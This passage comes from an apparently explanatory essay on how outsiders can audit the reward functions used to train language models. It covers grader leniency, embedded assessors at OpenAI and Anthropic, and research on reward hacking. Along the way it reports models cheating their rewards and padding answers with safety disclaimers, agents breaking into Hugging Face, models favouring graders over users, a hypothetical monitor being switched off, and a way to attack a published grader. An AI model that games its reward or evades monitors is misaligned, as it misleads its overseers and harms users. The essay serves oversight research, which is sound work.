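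A grade also depends on how strict the grader is. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve language models scored the same 977 exam essays, and the strictest and most lenient differed by 219 points on average. That is an average of about 44 points on each of the rubric's five parts, where adjacent grades are 40 points apart. All twelve had similar correlations with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), so a developer who checked only the correlations would not have noticed the difference in strictness.

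A grader's instructions also affect how lenient it is. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge whether answers to questions were accurate. More detailed instructions lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, though the judges' overall accuracy rarely changed much.

GRPO cancels any strictness that affects every answer equally, but a lenient grader can saturate a yes-or-no term by passing nearly every answer. The essay graders also compressed the scale. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Such compression would lower a term's effective weight unless the developer normalised each term separately.

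A grader's strictness is a problem for an auditor even when it does not affect training. If a log shows that 98% of answers passed "no judgemental language", the policy may be courteous or the grader may be lenient. Regrading the saved answers will not show which is true unless the auditor also knows how much the verdicts vary when the same grading is repeated. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran GPT-4.1 twice on the same pairs of answers with unchanged settings. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts.

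### Five criteria and one impression

Separate terms are useful to an inspector partly because each should provide evidence that the others do not. A good overall impression can lead people to rate unrelated qualities more highly, which psychologists call the halo effect. Language models seem to have a similar weakness. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) warn in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that these models often confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance.

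Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult user requests. Four graders compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They then considered how much each criterion should count for that request and gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted the equation

*oᵢ* = *β*₀ + Σ *βₖfᵢₖ* + *εᵢ*,

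where *oᵢ* is the overall verdict in comparison *i*, *fᵢₖ* is the score on criterion *k*, *βₖ* is the weight that the grader seems to give that criterion, and *εᵢ* is whatever the criteria leave unexplained. They also fitted a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores. These are the shares of variance in the verdicts that even the better-fitting version could not explain:

| Grader | Unexplained variance |
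|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Part of this has an innocent explanation. The instructions let graders weigh the criteria differently for each request, which an equation with fixed weights cannot capture. When run without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-32B also failed to give usable scores in 13% to 17% of cases, which counted as "no preference". Neither seems enough to explain a figure near 90%.

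The finding applies when a grader reads a rubric and returns a single rating, as in the version that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. It does not apply when ordinary code calculates the reward from the separate grades, because the terms then account for the entire reward.

Feuer and colleagues' other main result affects both designs. For most pairs of criteria, the scores had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged over the four graders. If *k* equally variable scores all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, averaging them reduces noise only as much as averaging

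*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent scores would. With five criteria and a correlation of 0.93, that is about 1.06. An inspector who saw five good grades would have little more evidence than from one.

That calculation assumes the correlation comes from the graders, but some of it must come from the answers. The models compared ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that would do worse than GPT-4 on almost any criterion. Answers from a single policy vary much less, so the correlation in a training run could be quite different. Feuer and colleagues also tested only one benchmark, with graders that are now old.

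There is only weak evidence that grading each criterion in a separate request reduces the halo effect. When Feuer and colleagues tried it, the scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the models stayed about the same. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical test, separate grading changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points. An auditor can test for a halo effect more directly by adding an insult to a polite refusal and regrading it. The score for judgemental language should change, but the score for disallowed content should not.

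Safety terms may need particular care, since GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no usable safety score in 33% of its comparisons, often answering "N/A" instead. If the software treats a missing score as neutral, the safety term can be absent from a third of the data even though the published rubric lists it.

### Rules that graders read differently

Even an accurate grader's scores depend on how the rule is interpreted. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. These forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A couple asked to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, and GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their safety. When told that time had passed, it released them under the same rule because confinement might now do more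 harm than good.

The researchers then measured such disagreements on 56 real rules from the constitution Anthropic wrote for training its Claude models. They asked five open models whether answers in WildChat conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two, including "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

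Five graders that each made independent mistakes 13% of the time would disagree in about half of all conversations, so that level of disagreement is compatible with fairly accurate graders. But disagreement in 85% of conversations is close to the 94% that five coin tosses would produce. The researchers had also rewritten the principles, which may have increased disagreement. Anthropic's originals are used to choose which of two answers fits a principle better, whereas the new versions set requirements for every answer. Some of these are hard to apply, such as requiring a soup recipe to indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

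For a finer measure, He and colleagues used entropy. If *P*(*y*) is the share of graders that give verdict *y*, the disagreement on one conversation is

*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*).

The entropy of the five graders' votes, in bits, is 0 when they all agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two.

Courts reduce this kind of disagreement by following principles of interpretation, so the researchers gave the graders similar guidance. In one of the twelve versions, they told the graders to read the rule narrowly, by its text, and in another, broadly, by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the graders had no guidance. Many kinds of guidance improved agreement on some rules, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

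Guidance could make all five graders agree on a reading that the developer never intended. It also becomes part of the rule they apply. Without guidance, the models generally chose broad readings, but most read a rule against toxicity and racism narrowly. An inspector therefore needs the grader's full instructions and the model's name and version, as well as the text of the criterion.

Narrow propositions like OpenAI's probably leave less room for interpretation than "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment", but precise, rigid rules can adapt badly to cases that nobody foresaw. He and colleagues point out that lawmakers sometimes choose broad standards for this reason.

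### Contradictions in the rules themselves

Rules can each be clear and still conflict. He et al. note that Anthropic's instruction to be as helpful as possible often clashes with its safety principles, and that the training method they examined has no settled way to decide which takes priority. In a weighted reward, the weights determine this, unless the grader has already resolved the conflict within one of the terms. For instance, a grader might mark a dangerous answer "unhelpful" because it is dangerous, and the reward would then count the danger twice.

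*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a larger search for such conflicts in the documents companies write to define how their models should behave. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between two values and collected answers from twelve leading models. They found contradictory principles, ambiguous passages, and guidance too coarse to distinguish good answers from mediocre ones. When the models disagreed strongly, their answers broke the written rules 5 to 13 times as often.

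Defenders of written rules can reply that the researchers found these faults because the rules were in writing. A reward model trained on human ratings may contain the same conflicts, but it has no sentences to compare. With a written rule, a developer can find the disputed cases, revise the wording and measure whether graders then agree more often. He et al. tried this with an automated rewriting process and report that judgements became more consistent, although the process used a single model prompted to read each rule in twelve ways.

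The reply is convincing for faults that make graders disagree, but weaker for faults they share. If every grader treats a warning as proof that an answer is safe, a search for disagreement will not reveal the error. To find such an error, an auditor would need people who know the rule's purpose to grade a sample of the policy's answers, including some that every grader passed.

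## Who gets to inspect the reward terms?

To regrade a sample of answers, an auditor needs the answers, the criteria and the grader's instructions. For most commercial models, only the developer has all three. Separate reward signals helped OpenAI's staff trace the goblins, but outsiders learned which signal was responsible only because the company chose to write about it.

### What anyone can read

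OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public, and both rank some principles above others. Neither gives a reward function that implements the ranking, so readers can't tell whether the training reward enforces it with a gate, a product or a large weight.

The documents are still useful to an outside auditor. In the sycophancy case, comparing the Model Spec with OpenAI's list of release tests would have exposed the gap, and outsiders can now make part of that comparison themselves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists several kinds of failure covered in its system cards (safety reports on its models) for GPT-6.2, including misleading users, exceeding permissions and not following the Model Spec. But the three approaches it describes all measure how models behave rather than disclose what training rewarded.

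OpenAI has disclosed more about its rewards in research papers and accounts of incidents. Set against the five checks an auditor would want to make, the public record looks like this:

| Check | Records needed | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|
| Are the right terms listed? | The terms used in production | Example propositions from the 2024 research |
| Does the grader apply them correctly? | Answers, grader instructions and verdicts | Code and example data from the same research |
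| What trade-offs do the weights imply? | Weights and the rule for combining terms | The formula *h* × *s* for GPT-5, but not what goes into either factor |
| Which term drove training? | Scores on each term throughout the run | A few figures about the Nerdy personality signal |
| What did the model learn? | The trained model | Access to released models |

Outsiders can carry out only the last check on a current model. For the other checks, they have examples of how such a reward could work, but these don't show how OpenAI's production reward works.

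### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to disclose the reward. It requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to keep technical documentation. Under *Annex XI* (2024), this documentation must describe the training process, including "what the model is designed to optimise for" and, where applicable, how much the various parameters matter.

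A strict regulator could read this as a demand for the reward terms and their weights, since the reward function is what reinforcement learning optimises. A provider could also try to satisfy it with one sentence, such as a statement that the model is trained to be helpful within a safety policy. The passage does not mention reward functions, and "parameters" could mean the numbers inside the neural network. The AI Act's *Annex XI* requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which should favour fuller answers from the largest developers.

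The file is not public. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, providers must, if asked, give it to national authorities or to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. Companies that build products on a model get separate information, listed in the Commission's *Annex XII*, which does not include what the model is designed to optimise for.

The European Commission (2025) also has a voluntary code of practice that providers can sign to show how they comply. Signatories commit to keeping the documentation up to date and to passing relevant information to companies that build on their models. The code encourages them to consider publishing some of the documentation but doesn't require it.

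Even on a generous reading, Annex XI would not give a regulator enough information for a full audit. A description of the training process could include every term and weight, which would let the regulator look for missing terms and calculate the stated trade-offs. But it would not include the grader's verdicts or the scores from the training run, so the regulator could not tell whether the grader was accurate or which term had the most influence.

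### Audits in the United States

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The agreement, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. OpenAI describes its own commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

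A reward that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is arguably a safety control. But the term "safety control" applies more naturally to monitoring systems and limits on what a model can access, and an auditor could examine those thoroughly without checking what the model was rewarded for. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 under SB 315 raise the same question of scope. If an auditor only checks whether a developer has followed its own safety plan, for example, the audit will cover the reward terms only if the plan does.

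### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of deception and skill at cyberattacks, among other things. These tests examined what a model could or would do, and the assessors did not need to know how OpenAI had trained it.

A programme announced on 16 November 2026 goes further. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations whose staff would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. It said they would get some of the resources its own researchers use, "including model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data", as well as monitoring systems and technical documentation. (A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for each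 organisation at length:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access that bears on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers | Checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, answers sampled in training, records from monitoring |
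| Transluce | How good OpenAI's internal alignment tests are | Selected tests, transcripts from training |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems |

None of these descriptions mentions reward functions, terms or weights. Source code and technical documentation could include them, but OpenAI says access depends on what each evaluation needs.

Apollo Research has the strongest case for seeing the reward terms. The first question in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether training encourages models to subvert the mechanisms that control them. Suppose a model completes a programming task by switching off a monitor. To find out whether training encouraged this, Apollo would need to know whether the model's points came from the finished program and whether any other term deducted points for tampering. Training data and intervention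 records might contain that information, or might show only what the model did. Apollo plans to publish a report on training incentives, which should show how much it was able to see.

METR's assessment could also show which reward signals gave misbehaviour higher scores, if the sampled answers come with a separate score for each signal. OpenAI already flags signs of misbehaviour throughout reinforcement learning, so METR could compare the scores of flagged and unflagged answers to the same prompt, much as OpenAI did with goblins. If METR received only the flags, it could count the failures but not tell whether the reward had encouraged them.

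Transluce will have a less direct view of the reward. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of tests that OpenAI runs on models after training, including tests for reward hacking. The reward hacking tests could show that a model exploits its reward without showing which term it exploits. Transluce can ask for more access and will publicly report what OpenAI refused.

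### How independent are the assessors?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the programme falls well short of this, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. A production reward function could easily count as intellectual property. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR had said that outside experts should ideally have the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

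Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

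This matters for rewards because people can have informal doubts before they measure anything, as happened with sycophancy and the goblins. An assessor who has every reward score but can't see those doubts might not know which words or habits to search for.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. His assessment seems fair, because inspecting training records would be a substantial improvement on testing finished models, but OpenAI decides which records the assessors see.

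OpenAI also has some control over what assessors can publish. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce must leave out any results about models used only inside the company, but the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive its complete report. The public may therefore learn that an assessor found a fault in a reward without learning what the fault was.

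Anthropic has given METR broader access. According to UA.News, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues and has given up the right to block METR's reports. It can still ask METR to remove information in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The examples given do not include reward terms. METR could therefore be well placed to examine Anthropic's rewards, but the reported arrangement does not require it to. Other assessors have less freedom, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need Anthropic's permission to publish.

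Access is only useful if the assessors have time to use it. After the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Per-term scores might reduce the workload because ordinary code can sort and compare them, but someone would still have to read the answers to judge whether the scores were right.

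### The case for opening the records

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the standard argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts to a model and read its answers. White-box access lets the auditor examine the network's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access provides information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as code, documentation, data and internal test results. They argue that both allow much more scrutiny than prompting alone, and that auditors should disclose what access they had so that readers can interpret their findings.

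Reward terms and logs are in the outside-the-box category. An auditor who prompts a model and finds that it scolds users cannot tell whether the reward had no term for scolding, the term had too little weight, or the grader missed the scolding. White-box access might not answer this either, because the reward function is not stored in the trained model.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more cautious. They conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access, partly because it balances the needs of an audit against trade secrets and privacy. They propose that any further access should depend on what the audit has to establish. Their disagreement with Casper and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Prompting may be enough to show whether a model gives dangerous instructions, but an auditor needs the training records to establish whether training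 rewarded those instructions.

Confidential access would let one auditor inspect the reward terms, whereas publication would let many people do so. Knox and colleagues found faults in published driving rewards that the designers and peer reviewers had missed. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Other researchers can't repeat an audit if its evidence stays in the developer's offices. When OpenAI announced rule-based rewards, it warned that handing safety checks to AI could reduce human oversight and amplify a grader's biases.

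### Trade secrets and attackers

Developers have two main reasons to keep reward terms private. The first is commercial, since a well-tuned set of criteria and weights takes a lot of work to develop and a competitor could easily copy it. This is a good reason not to publish the terms in full, but a weak reason to withhold them from a regulator or an embedded assessor bound by confidentiality. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards for such access, and OpenAI already uses some of them by having Transluce work on its premises with its devices.

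The second reason is that the details could help attackers. Suppose a developer published its grader's full instructions and the name of the model the grader runs on. An attacker could run the same grader on thousands of unsafe answers and keep those it marked as safe. If many of these were harmful instructions presented as fiction, the attacker would have reason to think training had rewarded such answers, and could ask the chatbot for a story containing the instructions. Auditors could run the same search and report the gap, but fixing it may require another training run, and the attacker can act immediately.

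Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is reasonable for faults in a grader if it has an end date. However, attackers do not always need inside information, since neutral wording was enough to get past the refusals of OpenAI's o3.

Publishing grader instructions could also affect later models, whose training data might include them. In its announcement, Apollo Research refers to earlier work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. A model trained on its grader's exact instructions might satisfy those preferences more easily, though this effect has not been measured.

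These risks vary with the type of record. Grader instructions would probably help an attacker most, and a complete rubric with its weights would be most valuable to a competitor. Summary statistics carry less of both risks. A developer could publish each safety term's pass rate, its standard deviation within groups and its graders' agreement with human experts, while showing the full instructions and logs only to assessors. An outsider could see from those figures that a safety term had stopped influencing training, or that its grader was wrong a fifth of the time, but would learn little about how to get a dangerous answer.

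## What happens to the qualities that no term mentions?

Pass rates, weights and grader instructions describe only the qualities that somebody put into the reward. Suppose a medical rubric checks that an answer lists three symptoms and recommends seeing a doctor, but has no criterion for length. If longer answers meet more criteria, training will make answers longer, even though every grade in the log may be correct.

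### Trading away whatever the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, treat omission as a problem of limited resources. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on shared resources, so increasing one eventually means reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. An AI system changes the world step by step until it cannot raise the reward further.

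In a small example, two attributes, *a* and *b*, share a budget of 10. People value them at √*a* + √*b*, but the reward is √*a* alone. Initially, *a* is 2.

| *a* | *b* | Reward, √*a* | True value, √*a* + √*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The true value rises at first, so a developer who checked when *a* reached 5 would think the reward was working. After that, the true value falls, slowly and then quickly. The last step raises the reward by 0.16 but lowers the true value by 0.84.

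Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could increase the reward by giving up a little of a missing attribute to get more of one that the reward includes.

They also work out when the damage has no limit. One condition is that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less and takes more resources to produce. The other condition is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example above, *b* can't fall below 0, and the true value never drops below 3.16. A chatbot's tone may be similar, since there is a limit to how rude a refusal can be. If the reward omits the harm that an answer helps someone do, the true value can fall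 much lower.

Choosing a better short list of reward terms may not help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends online content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the reward included, the system eventually left people worse off than at the start.

The model only partly fits language models. Completeness and brevity do compete for space in an answer, but courtesy takes few words, so a policy could remain polite without any reward for it. Developers also stop training at some point and usually penalise drift from the starting model. An incomplete reward therefore pushes a policy in the direction the theorem describes, but a real training run may stop well short of the worst case.

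Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies include revising the reward as conditions change. If the designers always reward the attributes that currently matter most, small steps are guaranteed to help, provided the system doesn't waste resources. In the table, they would reward *a* until it reached 5 and then stop. To do this, they would have to know how much people value *b*, information that an incomplete reward usually leaves out.

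### When an incomplete reward is safe

Some omissions are harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues illustrate this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. They ask whether the reward could ever rank one set of clean rooms above a set that is actually better.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Value in the reward | Can the reward prefer a worse result? |
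|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes, the attic alone beats the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes, the attic and bedroom beat the kitchen |

Roughly, designers can leave out details if the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail they include. A safety rubric that omits a few points of style could pass this test, but one that omits many minor details could fail it because their importance adds up.

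Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot does not randomize its choices. In the first row, the reward ignores the kitchen. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has an average true value of 1.5 but an average reward of 0.5. A robot that cleans only the attic has a true value of 1 and a reward of 1, so the worse robot gets the higher reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that can act at random, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does or treats them all as equal. This result applies to language models because they normally choose their words with some randomness. It also holds when only policies that already score well are considered. For any fixed, finite list of policies, there is always an imperfect reward that is safe, but training doesn't search a fixed list.

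This result is weaker than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts cases that training is very unlikely to reach, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change without being rewarded for it.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes a more practical definition to Laidlaw and colleagues. The definition applies to a reward that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it scores lower on the true reward than the reference policy does. If the reference is the policy before training, researchers can look for signs of hacking by comparing the model before and after training.

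### Readable rewards that failed suddenly

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made such comparisons in simulators of road traffic, an epidemic and blood-glucose control, and in an Atari game. They wrote nine readable but faulty rewards and trained agents of different sizes on each.

| Fault in the reward | Example | Cases where the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
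| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong or missing quality | Average speed instead of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Quality measured in too few places | Speed measured only near a merge | 1 of 1 |

Nine cases are too few to give reliable rates, but a wrong weight seems to have been less dangerous than a wrong or missing quality. A wrong weight still did harm in the Atari game, one of the three apparently safe cases, where longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

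In four of the five bad cases, behaviour changed abruptly once the agent's neural network passed a certain size. One agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway, and its reward used average speed in place of commuting time. Small networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the traffic, but larger ones learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. Stopping a car can raise the average speed even though its passengers never complete their commute. In an invented example, ten cars at 30 metres per second and one at a standstill average 27.3, which is higher than if all eleven slowed to 25 to let each other in.

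In the epidemic case, the reward covered public health and the economy but left out political opposition to restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues judged that the public might not have tolerated restrictions when it saw no emergency.

In most cases, the faulty reward and the true reward were strongly positively correlated, even after training. An auditor who found that good behaviour usually got more reward in a sample of ordinary behaviour could therefore have approved a reward that later failed. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how much their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors did little better than guessing, or worse than guessing, on at least one task.

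These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the agents were small networks trained from scratch. Later tests on language models do not support a simple rule that more capable models exploit their rewards more. *SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap between coding agents' scores on tests they could see and on hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a safety task with images. Under the better of two reward designs, the rate of reward hacking was 25.5% in a model with 2 billion parameters and 11.9% in one with 32 billion.

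The divergence between reward and true quality has held up better than the link with size. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked small language models during training and found that the true reward levelled off or dropped around when they began to cheat. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted older test environments, which include a hidden safety measure, for language models. Training reliably raised the visible reward, but the hidden safety measure did not improve and sometimes got worse.

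### The same judges, with and without the rubric

The second experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* is the closest test of what happens when a rubric omits a quality. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy they had trained with the stronger of their two graders and compared its answers with the untrained model's. The three frontier models that had checked the graders served as judges. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without them.

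The published counts by prompt exclude ties, so their percentages differ slightly, but they show the reversal just as clearly. On 304 of 432 prompts, the judges chose the trained model when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't.

The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
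| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Grader error is unlikely to explain the reversal, since this grader was about as accurate as the judges. But grader error did affect the size of the problem, because overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, fell more than twice as much in the runs with the weaker grader.

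The name "rubric-free" is slightly misleading, because the judges still rated five named qualities, including conciseness and relevance, though they had no list of criteria for each prompt. Their instructions also told them to pay special attention to correctness and to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This probably counted against the trained model. No doctors compared the answers overall, so the experiment doesn't establish which model would be better for patients. On HealthBench, whose rubrics doctors wrote, the trained model scored higher than the untrained one.

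### Rewards for what is present

To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts. Most rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and these presence criteria had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalised faults, such as false statements or invented details, had 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group.

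A rubric can end up this way because an author with a good answer at hand can list what it contains, but would find it much harder to list every way another answer might mislead, ramble or overstate its case.

During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers showed the largest gain of any category, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the rubric-free judges rated the policy's answers slightly less safe. Advice to see a doctor is a means of keeping the patient safe, and a policy can learn to add it without improving the rest of the answer. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows in a simple mathematical model that an agent that earns even a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal may stay there and never pursue the real one.

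The evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is correlational. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come from making more claims, not less reliable ones.

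The reward did include correctness, with 3.6% of the weight on criteria that asked the grader to verify it. The policy met slightly more of these criteria after training, even though the rubric-free judges rated correctness lower. A very small weight or a grader that overlooks errors could explain the lower ratings just as well as an omission could.

Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern on HealthBench, where presence criteria have only 76.1% of the weight. The overall rating fell by just 0.24, and they say the smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's better balance. But that balance can't explain the rubric-free ratings, because the policy had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges did not see them. The difference must come from something else, probably the prompts. A proper test would be to train two policies on the same prompts with different shares of weight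 on faults, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest as a next step.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a later paper, observed the same reversal but disputed that missing criteria explain it, and changed how the criteria were combined instead. In a weighted sum, a policy that gets the most important medical decision wrong can earn the points back by adding material nobody asked for. Grouping the existing criteria into units that an answer had to satisfy as a whole recovered a third of the lost quality, and having the grader score the entire list at once recovered nearly 40%. If these figures hold up, the way the criteria were combined caused a good part of the damage. More than half of the loss is still unexplained, so omissions may well have contributed.

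### Can developers add a penalty for each fault?

The obvious response is to add a term whenever someone finds a fault, such as a length penalty when answers are too long or a penalty for false claims. *RUBAS* has a correction of this kind. Its designers worried that an agent would leave out its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria, so they subtracted 0.6 points whenever the reasoning was empty.

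Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, argued that such corrections tend to fail predictably. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a system whose best-scoring option is *X*. If the designers add a penalty for *X*, the next-best option is often *X′*, the most similar option that avoids the penalty, because whatever made *X* score well usually makes *X′* score well too. With the *RUBAS* penalty, *X′* might be a single meaningless line of reasoning, since that is no longer empty.

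The argument applies only if the system searches for whatever scores well, has too many options for the designers to list all the neighbours of *X*, and lacks a complete definition of what people value. Noughts and crosses has so few options that designers could forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square was equivalent to it. But a system told to make people happy without giving them heroin could find another drug.

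Reinforcement learning on open-ended answers meets all three preconditions. A penalty on length might produce short answers full of unsupported claims, and a penalty on apologetic refusals might produce evasive ones. But the argument shows only that a bad behaviour close to the penalised one is likely to exist, not that training will produce it or that it will be as bad as the original. For example, brief, dense answers may be an improvement on long, wrong ones.

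The breadth of the penalty also matters. A penalty for using the phrase "studies show" is easy to avoid by rewording, but a penalty for making a false medical claim covers every such claim, including those nobody foresaw. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, one instruction not to do low-value things would be enough for a system that fully understood what people meant by "low-value", but a few labelled examples are unlikely to convey that meaning. This argument is less decisive for today's graders, which can interpret ordinary language well enough to apply fairly broad criteria. They can still miss false claims, so a broad penalty leaves fewer loopholes in the wording but depends more on the grader.

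A penalty can also fail without the policy finding a way around it, if the penalised behaviour gains more reward from other terms than the penalty takes away. The medical rubrics already had criteria against specific faults, such as inventing eligibility requirements, and these criteria carried 5% of the total weight. The policy satisfied 59.4% of them before training and 53.0% after it.

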